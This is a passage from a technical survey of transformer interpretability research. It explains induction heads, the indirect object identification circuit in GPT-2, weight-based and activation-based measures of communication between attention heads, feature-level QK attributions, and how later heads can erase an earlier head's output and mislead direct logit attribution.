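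Ablations in larger models support the same conclusion, but less convincingly, because the models had very low accuracy on the task even before any heads were removed. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports accuracy on synthetic induction before and after removing eight or nine previous-token heads from models with about a billion active parameters. Accuracy fell from 4.05% to 0% in Pythia 1B and from 1.00% to 0% in OLMo 1B, while removing the same number of random heads slightly raised it in both. In OLMoE, accuracy fell from 4.80% to 0.30%, but removing random heads also reduced it, to 1.30%.

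The two-head account of induction is also too simple, even for small models. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes a stricter test on a two-layer attention-only model. Causal scrubbing replaces activations with those from other texts wherever a hypothesis implies that the replacement should make no difference, then measures how much of the model's performance remains. The simple account explained 35% of the loss, and a slightly more general hypothesis explained 89%. When Elhage and colleagues corrected a software error, they had to add to their own account that two of their induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, the mechanism is even more complex in models with more layers and MLPs.

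We cannot tell from an induction head's attention pattern alone which kind of composition produced it. Because GPT-2 adds position vectors to the residual stream, an induction head can also work by Q-composition. An earlier head attends from the second A back to the first A and copies its position, and the induction head's query then looks for the next position. The resulting pattern is the same. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that described such a mechanism in GPT-2, but when they tested the induction heads in the IOI task, they found that the keys mattered and the queries had no significant effect.

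### Tracing the IOI circuit backwards

Wang and colleagues worked out the IOI circuit by working backward from the logits one step at a time. The first step led to the three name mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. (Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from 0.) They then needed to explain why these heads attend to "Mary".

An earlier head could influence the name movers through their queries, keys or values. Wang and colleagues set aside the values because the name movers simply copy. They also set aside the keys, reasoning that "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to contain much information about the task. They then used path patching on the queries at the final word, "to", and found four heads that affect them: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They named the four S-inhibition heads,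 where S stands for the subject, "John".

The S-inhibition heads attend from "to" to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. Their output contains information about where the first "John" was, even though they do not attend there, so an earlier head must have brought that information to the second "John". Path patching to the S-inhibition heads' values identified four such heads, in two groups. The duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. The induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". As in the "Granny" example, the induction heads find "went" through keys that previous-token heads have written.

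| Heads | Active at | Attend to | Output enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | First "John" | Keys of the induction heads |
| Duplicate-token heads 0.1, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | Values of the S-inhibition heads |
| Induction heads 5.5, 6.9 | Second "John" | "went" | Values of the S-inhibition heads |
| S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | Second "John" | Queries of the name movers |
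| Name mover heads 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | Logits |

The circuit uses all three kinds of composition. It also contains virtual attention heads, the kind that had little effect in the two-layer model. *Talking Heads* (2024) gives duplicate-token head 3.0 and S-inhibition head 7.9 as an example of V-composition. Together they move information from the first "John" to the second, then to the token "to".

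The full circuit has 26 heads, including negative name movers and backup name movers. When every other head is mean-ablated, the circuit keeps 87% of the model's logit difference. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) repeats the backward trace in GPT-2 Medium, a larger model, and finds the same arrangement, in which inhibition heads act on the queries of mover heads, and induction and duplicate-token heads act on the values of the inhibition heads.

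Later work found that the name movers' keys, which the earlier analysis ignored, can matter. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) uses sparse autoencoder features to study a variant of the sentence in which "John" is the correct answer. In that variant, the name movers attend to a key feature for a name that follows "and". They don't use this feature in the same way when the answer is "Mary", which comes before "and". The same heads can therefore produce the right answer by partly different mechanisms when one name in the sentence changes.

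### Induction heads that supply a position

On repeated random tokens, induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 find the previous occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. In the Mary sentence, the token they would copy is "went", which doesn't help predict "Mary". So what do the S-inhibition heads get from the induction heads?

Wang and colleagues first separated two kinds of information in the S-inhibition heads' output. The token signal identifies the repeated name, and the position signal identifies where it first occurred. To change one without the other, the researchers took the heads' outputs from altered sentences. Swapping the two names in the opening clause, for example, reverses the position signal but leaves "John" as the repeated name. The resulting logit differences were:

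| | Position signal intact | Position signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Token signal intact | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Token signal from an unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Token signal reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A negative number means the model prefers "John". Reversing the token signal weakens the preference for "Mary", while reversing the position signal makes the model prefer "John". The results fit the sum 2.31p + 0.99t, where p is 1 or −1 for an intact or reversed position signal, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. The average error is 7% of the original logit difference.

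Wang and colleagues then replaced the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads together. When the replacement outputs came from sentences with an altered position signal, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When the replacement outputs came from sentences with a different repeated name in the same positions, the fall was less than 8% as large. The induction heads in this circuit therefore help to supply a position, and the identity of the token hardly matters. Because the experiment patched both groups at once, it does not show how much of the signal comes from induction heads alone. Wang and colleagues also did not work out how these heads encode the position.

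Head 5.5 is an induction head, and a researcher who studied it by itself would have good evidence for saying so. But a researcher who relied on that label would wrongly predict what the head contributes here, because the S-inhibition heads use its output for something other than copying.

Even "position" was an imprecise description. Wang and colleagues guessed that the signal encodes the distance between the two occurrences of "John", partly because adding words at the start of the sentence made no difference. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found three features in the output of layer 5 whose removal noticeably reduced the logit difference. All three respond to a repeated name depending on whether it first appeared before or after "and".

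To test this without relying on the features, Kissane and colleagues replaced the output of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with output from very different sentences. These sentences had other names and extra text at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, measured against zero ablation. When they instead changed only the word "and" to "alongside", it kept only 43%.

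This result is evidence against both the distance explanation and the idea that the heads record only whether the repeated name came first or second. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, still describes the signal in terms of that order. The descriptions are hard to tell apart on Wang and colleagues' data because all 15 of their templates join the two names with "and".

Other heads use the S-inhibition signal too. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) breaks weight matrices into smaller components and finds that parts of head 8.6's output also feed the queries of 11.10, a negative name mover. Removing 8.6 would therefore disturb heads with opposite effects on the output.

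### Other models, other circuits

Not every model solves the IOI task in this way, and heads with the same attention pattern can help performance in one model and hurt it in another. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares three models with about a billion active parameters each and finds a different arrangement in each. In one, removing the previous-token heads cut performance by 82 percentage points, while removing the heads that attend like name movers improved it by 7 points. In OLMo, late heads that attend to the subject and suppress it contribute most. In OLMoE, name movers determine which name ranks first, and S-inhibition heads affect the size of its lead.

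Experiments on very small models show that models can solve the same task in different ways. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained models without MLPs on a simplified version of the task. Each sequence consists of a start marker, two different names, one of those names again, and an end marker, at which the model has to predict the other name. With six names there are 60 possible sequences.

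A model with one layer and one head could narrow the answer down to the two names in the sequence but gave each a probability of about 0.5. With two heads in the same layer, it reached perfect accuracy. Heads in the same layer can't compose, because neither reads the other's output. Adhikari found that one head writes roughly the sum of the two names and the other writes roughly the correct name minus the incorrect one:

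(correct + incorrect) + (correct − incorrect) = 2 × correct

Adhikari also trained a model with two layers and one head in each. Its heads learned to compose, although the model could have used the same solution, with each head writing to its own part of the stream. To measure each kind of composition, Adhikari subtracted the first head's output from the input to the second head's queries, keys or values.

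| Removed from the second head's | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Queries | About 100% |
| Values | About 93% |
| Keys | About 27% |

In these figures, the values play a much larger role than the keys, although the paper's abstract attributes the composition mainly to "query-key interactions". The figures add up to far more than 100%, so they are not shares of a total. The second head needs the first head's output in both its queries and its values, and losing either ruins the prediction.

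These models are much simpler than GPT-2. Every training batch contained all 60 sequences, so perfect accuracy does not show that a model would work on a new name or a longer sentence. But the models establish that this fixed-format version of the task does not require composition. Adhikari suggests that the two-layer model composes because training reaches that solution more easily than one that keeps the two heads' outputs separate.

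### A head that attends to the odd one out

The examples so far come from small models or artificial tasks. Luger and colleagues studied a head in the middle layers of Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends mostly between places, but also involves some people and teams. At first its attention patterns made little sense. From "Knicks" it attended to "Kidd", but from "Nets" it did not, although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets.

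Luger and colleagues suspected that the head attends less between things that belong together. To test this, they generated 185 sentences that list five cities and say they are all in a certain country, though only four are. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four. They call this behavior same-set suppression.

They found the reason in the head's queries and keys. They computed the head's query for each country in a short sentence about that country, and its key for each city in a short sentence about that city, then subtracted the average query from the queries and the average key from the keys. The cosine similarity between a country's query and the keys of its own cities averaged −0.47, compared with 0.01 for cities in other countries. In the residual stream, before the head applies its query and key matrices, a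 country and its own cities have a similarity of 0.17, so the matrices reverse the relationship.

Studying this head alone worked here, since its own matrices account for the suppression. But in the test sentences, the relevant content was at the tokens that name it, and in ordinary text it may be at other tokens. For example, in the text about a trip to Zambia described earlier, this same head attended to the word "a" because of K-composition with an earlier head.

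The researchers also replaced "Ivory Coast" with Zambia's capital, Lusaka, which reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.10, about as much as "Zambia" had. For the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27. The head therefore responds less when the two places match, but most of the drop from 0.87 also occurs with a typical country that does not match, so something about "Ivory Coast" itself must contribute. Luger and colleagues say they only partly understand this head. Some of the texts it responds to strongly have nothing to do with places, and others mention only places from the same region.

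Replacing the country also changes the query but not the key at "a", so this experiment doesn't test the earlier head's part in the explanation. Luger and colleagues identified the earlier head by ranking all the model's heads by how strongly they attended from "a" to the Zambian nonprofit's name, then confirming that its OV circuit writes the features that the later head's keys read.

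## Measuring which heads pass information to each other

Luger and colleagues could trace the Zambia features to one earlier head because they already knew which two tokens that head had to connect. Without that knowledge, a researcher needs a score for how strongly each pair of heads is connected. The score can be calculated from the weights, for all pairs at once and without running the model on any text, or from the activations on a particular input.

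### The composition score

Elhage and colleagues introduced the standard measure based on weights. Let W be the matrix through which the earlier head writes, its W_OV. Let R be the matrix through which the later head reads, which is W_QK for K-composition, the transpose of W_QK for Q-composition and W_OV for V-composition. The composition score is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Dividing by the two norms keeps large matrices from scoring highly just because they are large. The score is 0 if the later head reads nothing that the earlier head writes, and it can't exceed 1.

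Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, calls C the coupling coefficient and extends it to MLP neurons and the embedding matrices. The singular value decomposition splits R into read directions and W into write directions, and Wang shows that

C² = Σ_k Σ_l p_k q_l cos² θ_kl

where p_k is the share of R's total squared strength in its read direction k, q_l is the share of W's in its write direction l, and θ_kl is the angle between the two directions. C² is thus a weighted average of squared cosines. If one rotates either head's directions at random, the average value of C² is exactly 1/d, where d is the width of the residual stream. In GPT-2 small d is 768, so C is about 0.036 for a chance pair.

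The weighting matters a great deal. Suppose the stream has four dimensions, so the C² expected by chance is 0.25. Suppose also that the earlier head writes along two perpendicular directions, a and b, with 90% of its squared strength in a.

| The later head's reading strength | C² |
|---|---|
| 90% along a, 10% along b | 0.82 |
| 10% along a, 90% along b | 0.18 |

In both rows, the later head reads exactly the two directions that the earlier head writes. The second pair still scores below chance because the later head reads most strongly from the direction that the earlier head writes most weakly.

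### Channels one or two dimensions wide

Elhage and colleagues used the score on small attention-only models. *Talking Heads* applied it to GPT-2 small and found that heads that interact in the IOI circuit did not reliably score higher than random heads. The formula above suggests one reason. If an earlier head writes with equal strength along 64 directions, and a later head reads one of them at 15 times the chance level of C² and the rest at chance, the score for the whole pair rises only from 0.036 to 0.040.

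*Talking Heads* addressed this by splitting W_OV into its 64 singular components and scoring each one separately. For the connection from S-inhibition head 8.6 to name mover head 9.9, one component scored five standard deviations above the average for head 8.6's components. The other S-inhibition heads also had one dominant component, and duplicate-token head 3.0 had two that stood out in its connection to the S-inhibition heads. These heads therefore appear to pass information through one or two of the residual stream's 768 dimensions.

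To test this causally, the researchers used an inhibition score, which is 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first occurrence of the repeated name. Removing the dominant component from one S-inhibition head generally lowered the score by 7% to 14%, although the effect was weak for head 7.3. The researchers also tried keeping only one component in each S-inhibition head. The average inhibition score fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when they chose the components by composition score, and to 0.04 when they chose the ones with the largest singular values. The strongest write direction of these heads is therefore not the one that affects 9.9, and a researcher who labeled only a head's top singular vectors could miss the signal.

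The researchers then replaced a head's output with a multiple of the dominant write direction. Head 9.9 avoided the first name when the multiple had one sign and the second name when it had the other. Because this vector came from the weights and contained nothing about the names in the sentence, the channel must carry a position, which agrees with the patching experiments on the IOI circuit.

The method did not work for every kind of composition. No component stood out between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5, the textbook case of K-composition. The method can also find a connection whose purpose remains uncertain. Head 8.3, which earlier studies of the IOI circuit had not mentioned, has a component that scores highly with 9.9. It fails the copying test, and removing the component changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01. On other sentences, 8.3 attends from a verb to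 a noun that could be its object, such as from "eating" to "pork". But adding its output direction to the stream changed 9.9's attention inconsistently.

### Comparing subspaces instead

Yamagiwa and colleagues deal with the weighting problem by ignoring strength altogether. Their projection kernel compares the 64-dimensional subspace that one head writes to with the 64-dimensional subspace that another head's queries, keys or values read from:

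PK = cos² θ_1 + cos² θ_2 + ... + cos² θ_64

Here θ_1 is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. θ_2 is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the first two, and so on. In GPT-2 small, PK is 64 for identical subspaces and about 5.3 for random ones. In the four-dimensional example, where the sum has only two terms, PK is at its maximum of 2 for both rows of the table.

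Across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, the two measures largely agree, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. But among pairs in the top 3% by either measure, the correlations range from −0.25 to 0.19. Researchers mostly look at the top pairs, so their choice of measure strongly affects which connections they find.

Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the measures by ranking all pairs of heads with each one and checking how early heads with known roles in the IOI task appeared. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the projection kernel averaged 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. The projection kernel also did better in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. However, the test doesn't check whether the two heads in a pair interact, and heads without known roles also communicate. For V-composition, two general measures of matrix similarity scored higher than the projection kernel.

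Head 4.7 also stood out as a hub under the projection kernel, with high values both for what it reads from earlier heads and for what later heads read from it. In this head, each position mostly attends to itself, so the head may only repeat information that the residual stream would have carried forward anyway. Yamagiwa and colleagues leave open how much 4.7 contributes beyond that.

### A map of the whole model

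Wang computed C for every possible pair of writer and reader heads in seven models. GPT-2 small has 9,504 such pairs and three kinds of composition, which gives 28,512 candidate channels. Averaged over the three kinds, 47% of channels lie at least two standard deviations above chance and 42% at least two below it. In an untrained copy of the model, about 2% are that far from chance on each side, so training produces both extremes. V-composition has the most uneven split, with 65% of pairs below chance. This fits Elhage and colleagues' finding that V-composition contributed little in their small models.

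Nearly half of all channels score well above chance, so chance is not a useful cutoff. Wang instead compared each channel with others of the same kind that span the same number of layers and selected 1,051 outliers, limiting the expected share of false positives to 5%. The median distance between writer and reader in the selected channels was five layers, compared with four for all eligible pairs. The share of head pairs with at least one selected channel rose from 6.4% for neighboring layers to 12.5% for the first and last layers. These figures show that distant pairs include more outliers, but not necessarily that they have higher scores, because the comparison group changes with distance.

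The map recovers some of the known connections between heads without running the model. Previous-token head 4.11 was the highest-ranked K-composition writer for every induction head in GPT-2 small. A clustering algorithm divided the heads into five communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five that Wang had identified as induction heads from their behavior, as well as name movers 9.6 and 9.9.

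Wang tested this community on texts of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The drop in loss from the first half to the second measures how well the model copies from context. Wang then mean-ablated different sets of heads.

| Heads ablated in GPT-2 small | Copying lost |
|---|---|
| The five induction heads | 60.8% |
| The community's other 25 heads | 72.9% |
| All 30 heads | 94.7% |
| Random sets of 30 heads from the same layers | Under 3% |

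Wang attributes the difference between the first and third rows to redundant heads that studies of single heads miss. This must be at least partly right, since 39% of the copying survived without the five induction heads. But the other 25 heads include 4.11, which supplies the induction heads' keys, so the second row partly measures composition rather than extra heads that copy. The contrast was much larger in GPT-2 Medium, where ablating the top five induction heads removed 4.7% of copying and ablating their community of 47 removed 93.4%. The experiment is uninformative in GPT-Neo-125M because ablating random sets of heads from the same layers also removed 97%.

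Wang also pooled the weights of all heads to find directions in the residual stream that many of them share. Wang chose two of the ten strongest directions, those that carry the most information about position relative to token identity, and deleted them from the stream at every layer. This reduced copying by 82% to 96% in six models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, while deleting two random directions reduced it by at most 3%.

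The deletion also damaged ordinary prediction, which weakens this result as evidence for a dedicated induction channel. In the three GPT-2 models, the loss on natural text rose by 1.3 to 3.4 nats (units of natural logarithm). A rise of 1.3 nats means that the probability of the correct token fell to about a quarter of its previous value, on a geometric average. In the three Pythia models, the loss rose by 8.1 to 9.7 nats. A model that guesses uniformly among 50,000 tokens has a total loss of 10.8 nats, so these models could no longer predict much. For the Pythia models, Wang also needed activations to estimate how the stream represents position, so the directions were not chosen from weights alone.

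### Permitted channels and used channels

The map shows which channels the weights permit, but Wang states that it doesn't show which ones carry information on a given text. For a channel to carry information, the earlier head has to attend to something it can read, and its output has to land at a position where the later head can use it. C doesn't account for either condition. For neurons, Wang did find a link between weights and activations. When one neuron's write direction closely matched another's read direction, their activations had a median absolute correlation of 0.31 on natural text, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. Wang leaves the corresponding measurement for heads to future work.

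Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, found that most earlier heads write at least something into the subspaces that a later head's queries and keys read. Most of that contact may have no effect on what the model does, so detecting contact while the model runs is also not enough to show which connections between heads matter.

The weights between features have a similar problem. A model can represent more features than its stream has dimensions if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Suppose a head copies everything in that plane unchanged, so that W_OV acts as the identity. The weight f_tᵀ W_OV f_s is then 1 from each feature to itself and −0.5 to each of the others. The negative weights exist only because three directions in a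 plane can't all be perpendicular, and the features they connect may be unrelated.

Some weights between features affect a model's activations but don't help its predictions, and often make them slightly worse. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. Discarding all small weights would not isolate the useful ones, because useful weights and interference weights can be the same size. In one toy experiment, Olah and colleagues trained two models on the same task from different random starts. The useful weights were positive in both models, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. A direct test would delete each weight in turn and measure the loss, but a dictionary of ten million features has 100 trillion pairs to test.

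Olah and colleagues suspect that interference weights are the main obstacle to explaining a whole model from its weights, though they call their note preliminary and have low confidence in its claims. Studying one input at a time avoids much of the difficulty, because only a small share of features are active on any one text.

### Attention-causal communication

Measurement on an input starts from a single event, in which a head attends from position i to position j. Franco and Crovella apply the singular value decomposition to W_QK, with strengths σ_k, query-side directions u_k and key-side directions v_k. Leaving out bias terms, the attention score becomes

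score(i, j) = Σ_k (x_i · u_k) σ_k (v_k · x_j) / 8

On IOI sentences in GPT-2 small, 20 or fewer of the 64 terms typically accounted for the score, and often only two or three did. The rest roughly canceled out. The terms that mattered varied with the input, which a fixed composition score can't capture. Franco and colleagues later tested their theory of why these directions line up with features, and its predictions held in GPT-2 and Pythia.

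In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) start with a head that attends to a pair of tokens. They look for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace, such that the head would not have attended to that pair if those components had not written to that subspace. They call what passes between the components attention-causal communication.

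Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, present an improved method, ACC++, which works as follows.

1. Split the stream at position i into the outputs of the embedding and all earlier heads and MLPs.
2. Project each output onto each direction u_k. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. A head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 small has 118 × 64 = 7,552 candidates on the query side.
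3. Estimate how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight, using gradients.
4. Remove the candidates in order of their contribution until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals.
5. Do the same on the key side with the directions v_k, then repeat the whole procedure for each earlier head that sent a signal.

Steps 3 and 4 use the attention weight after the softmax rather than the score. A signal that raises the scores of all positions equally doesn't change the attention weights, so the method leaves it out. The 2025 version used a linear approximation and found much larger circuits, with an average of 7,086 connections on IOI sentences in Gemma-2 2B, compared with 215 for this version. The method needs only one run of the model and no altered sentences.

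ACC++ shows that a head can respond to different signals in sentences that call for the same behavior. In GPT-2 small, the IOI circuits split cleanly into two groups according to whether the correct name came first or second. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads wrote a signal at "Kelly" that an automatic labeler described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 wrote a matching signal at "to", which led name mover 9.9 to attend to "Kelly". When the correct name came first, 9.9 relied on more general cues about sentence structure, and its combined query-side signal pointed in a partly opposite direction. In Pythia-160M, the circuits varied more with the wording than with the order of the names.

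The labels should be treated with some caution. Franco and colleagues counted a signal as interpretable if a language model judge matched its description to texts with a strong signal more often than to random texts. By this modest standard, 63% of signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The method can also trace a signal back to an MLP but can't show what caused the MLP to write it. Its criterion concerns attention, so a signal's effect on the model's answer needs a separate test. Franco and colleagues ran such tests for IOI and found that removing signals often affected performance while barely changing the residual stream.

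### QK attributions

Singular directions belong to a particular head and need labels before anyone can interpret them. Kamath and colleagues use features from a sparse autoencoder instead. They write the stream at each position as a sum of active features, a constant bias and an error term for whatever the features miss. If feature a has activation α_a at the query position and feature b has activation β_b at the key position, then

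score(i, j) = Σ_a Σ_b α_a β_b (f_aᵀ W_QK f_b) / 8 + terms with the bias or the error

for a head of GPT-2's size. Each term in the double sum is a QK attribution, the amount that one pair of features adds to the score or subtracts from it. With activations of 2 and 3 and a weight of 4 between the features, a pair contributes 2 × 3 × 4 / 8 = 3. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* pursues the same goal by another route. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* identifies low-rank parts of the space shared by queries and keys, then attributes attention scores to those parts.

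An attention score can have several independent causes. Claude Haiku 3.5 completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". In the heads responsible for this completion, a "Mary" feature at the query matched a "token after Mary" feature at the key, as in ordinary induction. Separately, features for the name of an aunt or uncle matched each other. The same heads also attended more to names in general, because the query's bias interacted with name features in the keys.

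### Head loadings

QK attributions explain why a head attends somewhere but not whether its output matters. For that, Kamath and colleagues use the feature-based measure of a head's contribution described earlier, which they call a head loading. If feature s at one position influences feature t at another position in the next layer, the loading of head h on this connection is

loading_h = a_s a_t (f_tᵀ W_OV^h f_s) A^h

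where a_s and a_t are the activations of the two features and A^h is the head's attention weight from t's position to s's position. A head gets a high loading only if it attends to the right place and its value-output map turns s into t.

This works because the two features are in adjacent layers. An earlier method from the same group, attribution graphs, linked features that could be many layers apart, so the information could pass through a chain of heads. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information can take 13 routes through each layer, since it can pass through any of the heads or stay in the residual stream. That gives 13³ = 2,197 paths across three layers and about 138 billion across ten, without counting the intermediate positions.

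Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features at every layer, which they call checkpointing. Each connection then spans one layer and has a single loading for each head in that layer. They also considered placing features on attention outputs or using multi-token transcoders, which replace attention layers with other units, but errors built up across layers. With checkpointing, however, connections through MLPs are no longer linear, so an attribution may hold only for the exact prompt analyzed.

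Head loadings and QK attributions together can reconstruct a circuit. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Kamath and colleagues first found the heads that carried "Sally" to the final "Aunt". These heads attended to "Sally" partly because features there marked it as the name of an aunt or uncle. They then looked for the heads that carried information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally". Nearly all the strong connections passed through the same few heads, which matched a "first name" feature with a "title preceding name" feature. These heads acted as previous-token heads, but they selected the title at least partly by its content.

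To test the explanation, the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the keys of the heads with high loadings. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The researchers had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many, which suggests that the other heads compensate for the intervention.

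### Checking whether a banana is yellow

Claude Haiku 3.5 answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the color of a banana and compare it with the stated color, but they found no clear evidence that it does.

Tracing the answers backward showed that "Yes" depended on a feature for correct answers, which depended on one for plausible properties of things. "No" depended on a feature for false statements about equalities, which depended on one for discordant statements. The plausible-property and discordant-statement features both received their main input from the "banana" token. But the features on that token were mostly generic noun features, and their small differences between the two prompts did not explain the opposite answers.

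The head loadings did. One set of heads, which the researchers call concordance heads, carried the information in the yellow prompt, and another set, the discordance heads, carried it in the red prompt. The QK attributions explained why each set attended to "banana":

| Feature at the query | Feature at the key | Concordance heads' score | Discordance heads' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Banana | Raised | Lowered |
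| Red | Banana | Lowered | Raised |

The comparison therefore takes place in the QK circuits, and an explanation based only on what the heads copy from "banana" would miss it.

In the main intervention, the researchers used the yellow prompt and changed only the query input to these heads, strengthening one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". In other experiments, scaling the output of one concordance or discordance head was enough to reverse an answer, and scaling several had a stronger effect. These results show that the heads can control the answer, but not that a single head does so at its normal strength.

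Changing "No" to "Yes" through concordance heads took larger interventions than changing "Yes" to "No" through discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may check different aspects of a statement, so that one failed check is enough for a "No", but they did not test this directly.

The same heads also distinguished 18+5=23 from 18+6=23. A query feature for numbers separated by 5 raised the concordance heads' score when the second number was 5 and lowered the score when that number was 6. It had the opposite effects on the discordance heads. The eigenvalues of W_QK provide some independent support. They were mostly positive for concordance heads and mostly negative for discordance heads, which fits a preference for matches in the first set and mismatches in the second. This check requires neither features nor a prompt, but it would have been hard to guess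 what the heads compare without the traced examples.

### Competition, errors and single prompts

QK attributions add up to the attention score for one position, but the attention weight also depends on the scores at other positions. A token with a score of 5 receives over 99% of the attention if the only other token has a score of 0, and half if the other token also has a score of 5. A head may therefore attend to "banana" partly because something lowers the score of another token. Kamath and colleagues compute attributions for every position but have no automatic way to find such effects. ACC++ handles this better because it ranks signals by their effect on the attention weight.

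Reconstruction error is a separate problem, since whatever the autoencoder fails to capture remains in an error term with no interpretation. In the multiple-choice question about World War II, the researchers couldn't fully explain how the model computed the "correct answer" feature at "1945", because the inputs from other tokens were hidden in error terms.

Loadings and QK attributions also use activations from one run of the model. Kamath and colleagues name each head for its role on the prompt they are studying, and generally don't expect that to be its only role. The answer selection head, for example, is also active outside multiple-choice questions. Franco and colleagues traced many prompts and clustered the circuits, which can show how much a head's inputs vary, but only across the kinds of sentences tested.

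## How later parts of the model suppress or erase a head's output

A later component can read a head's output and write the negative of that output back into the residual stream. This shrinks or erases the head's contribution before the unembedding, even when nothing has been ablated.

### Direct logit attribution

Researchers often rank heads by their direct effect on a logit, a practice known as direct logit attribution (DLA). Computing these effects takes only one run of the model, but the ranking can be misleading. Suppose, for example, that the residual stream has three entries, there is no normalization, and a token has the unembedding vector (1, 0, 1).

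| Component | Writes | Contribution to the token's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Early head | (4, 0, 0) | 4 |
| Later head, which reads the first entry and writes its negative | (−4, 0, 0) | −4 |
| Another component | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Final stream | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |

DLA attributes 4 to the early head, although the whole logit is only 1. If a researcher ablates the early head, the later head reads zero from the first entry and writes nothing. The logit is still 1, so the early head's total effect on it is zero. The attributions are correct, since 4 − 4 + 1 = 1, but the 4 is misleading without the −4 that it causes. The early head may still be useful if some component reads the first entry before the later head clears it.

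Elhage and colleagues suggested that models might erase information in this way to free up space in the residual stream. The MLPs in the first half of a 50-layer model have about 100 times as many neurons in total as the stream has dimensions, so dimensions should be scarce. They had seen hints of such "memory management", including heads that mostly attend to the current token and have large negative eigenvalues in W_OV. They noted that these heads might delete information only under some conditions.

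### Erasure in a four-layer model

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in gelu-4l, a model with four layers, eight heads per layer and a stream of 512 entries. To measure how much of a vector b is present in a vector a, they used the projection ratio:

PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

The ratio is 1 if a contains all of b, 0 if it contains none, and negative if a points against b. On 300 samples of training text, the ratio for head 0.2's output rose to about 1 when the head wrote to the stream, stayed there through layer 1, and fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of those eight heads wrote in a direction opposing head 0.2's output, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of it.

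The six heads might have written the same vectors regardless of head 0.2's output. To test this, the researchers subtracted that output from the input to the values in layer 2, which blocks V-composition and leaves everything else in place. The ratio after layer 2's attention was then 0.91, so most of the erasure depends on what head 0.2 writes.

They next used DLA to measure contributions to the gap between the model's top two predictions at every position in 30 texts. The contribution from the part of the six heads' output that came from reading head 0.2 had a correlation of −0.70 with head 0.2's own contribution, and on average canceled about 61% of it. The cancellation is hard to see without isolating that part. A forum post on the same project, *An adversarial example for direct logit attribution*, reports a correlation of only −0.16 for the six heads' full output, possibly because the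 heads also do unrelated work.

Janiak and colleagues built prompts on which DLA would be misleading. They chose four tokens whose unembedding vectors align with head 0.2's output, then wrote a prompt for each that the model completes with that token. The prompt for "bottom" was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". By DLA, head 0.2 appears to help the model prefer "bottom" to "top". But when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its attribution hardly changed, so the head was not using the prompt to find the answer. The same test greatly changed the attributions of four other high-scoring heads.

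The researchers picked these tokens to make direct logit attribution (DLA) fail, and they studied one head in one small model, so their results don't show how common the problem is. They recommend comparing prompts with different correct answers and checking DLA against activation patching, which replaces activations with those from another input.

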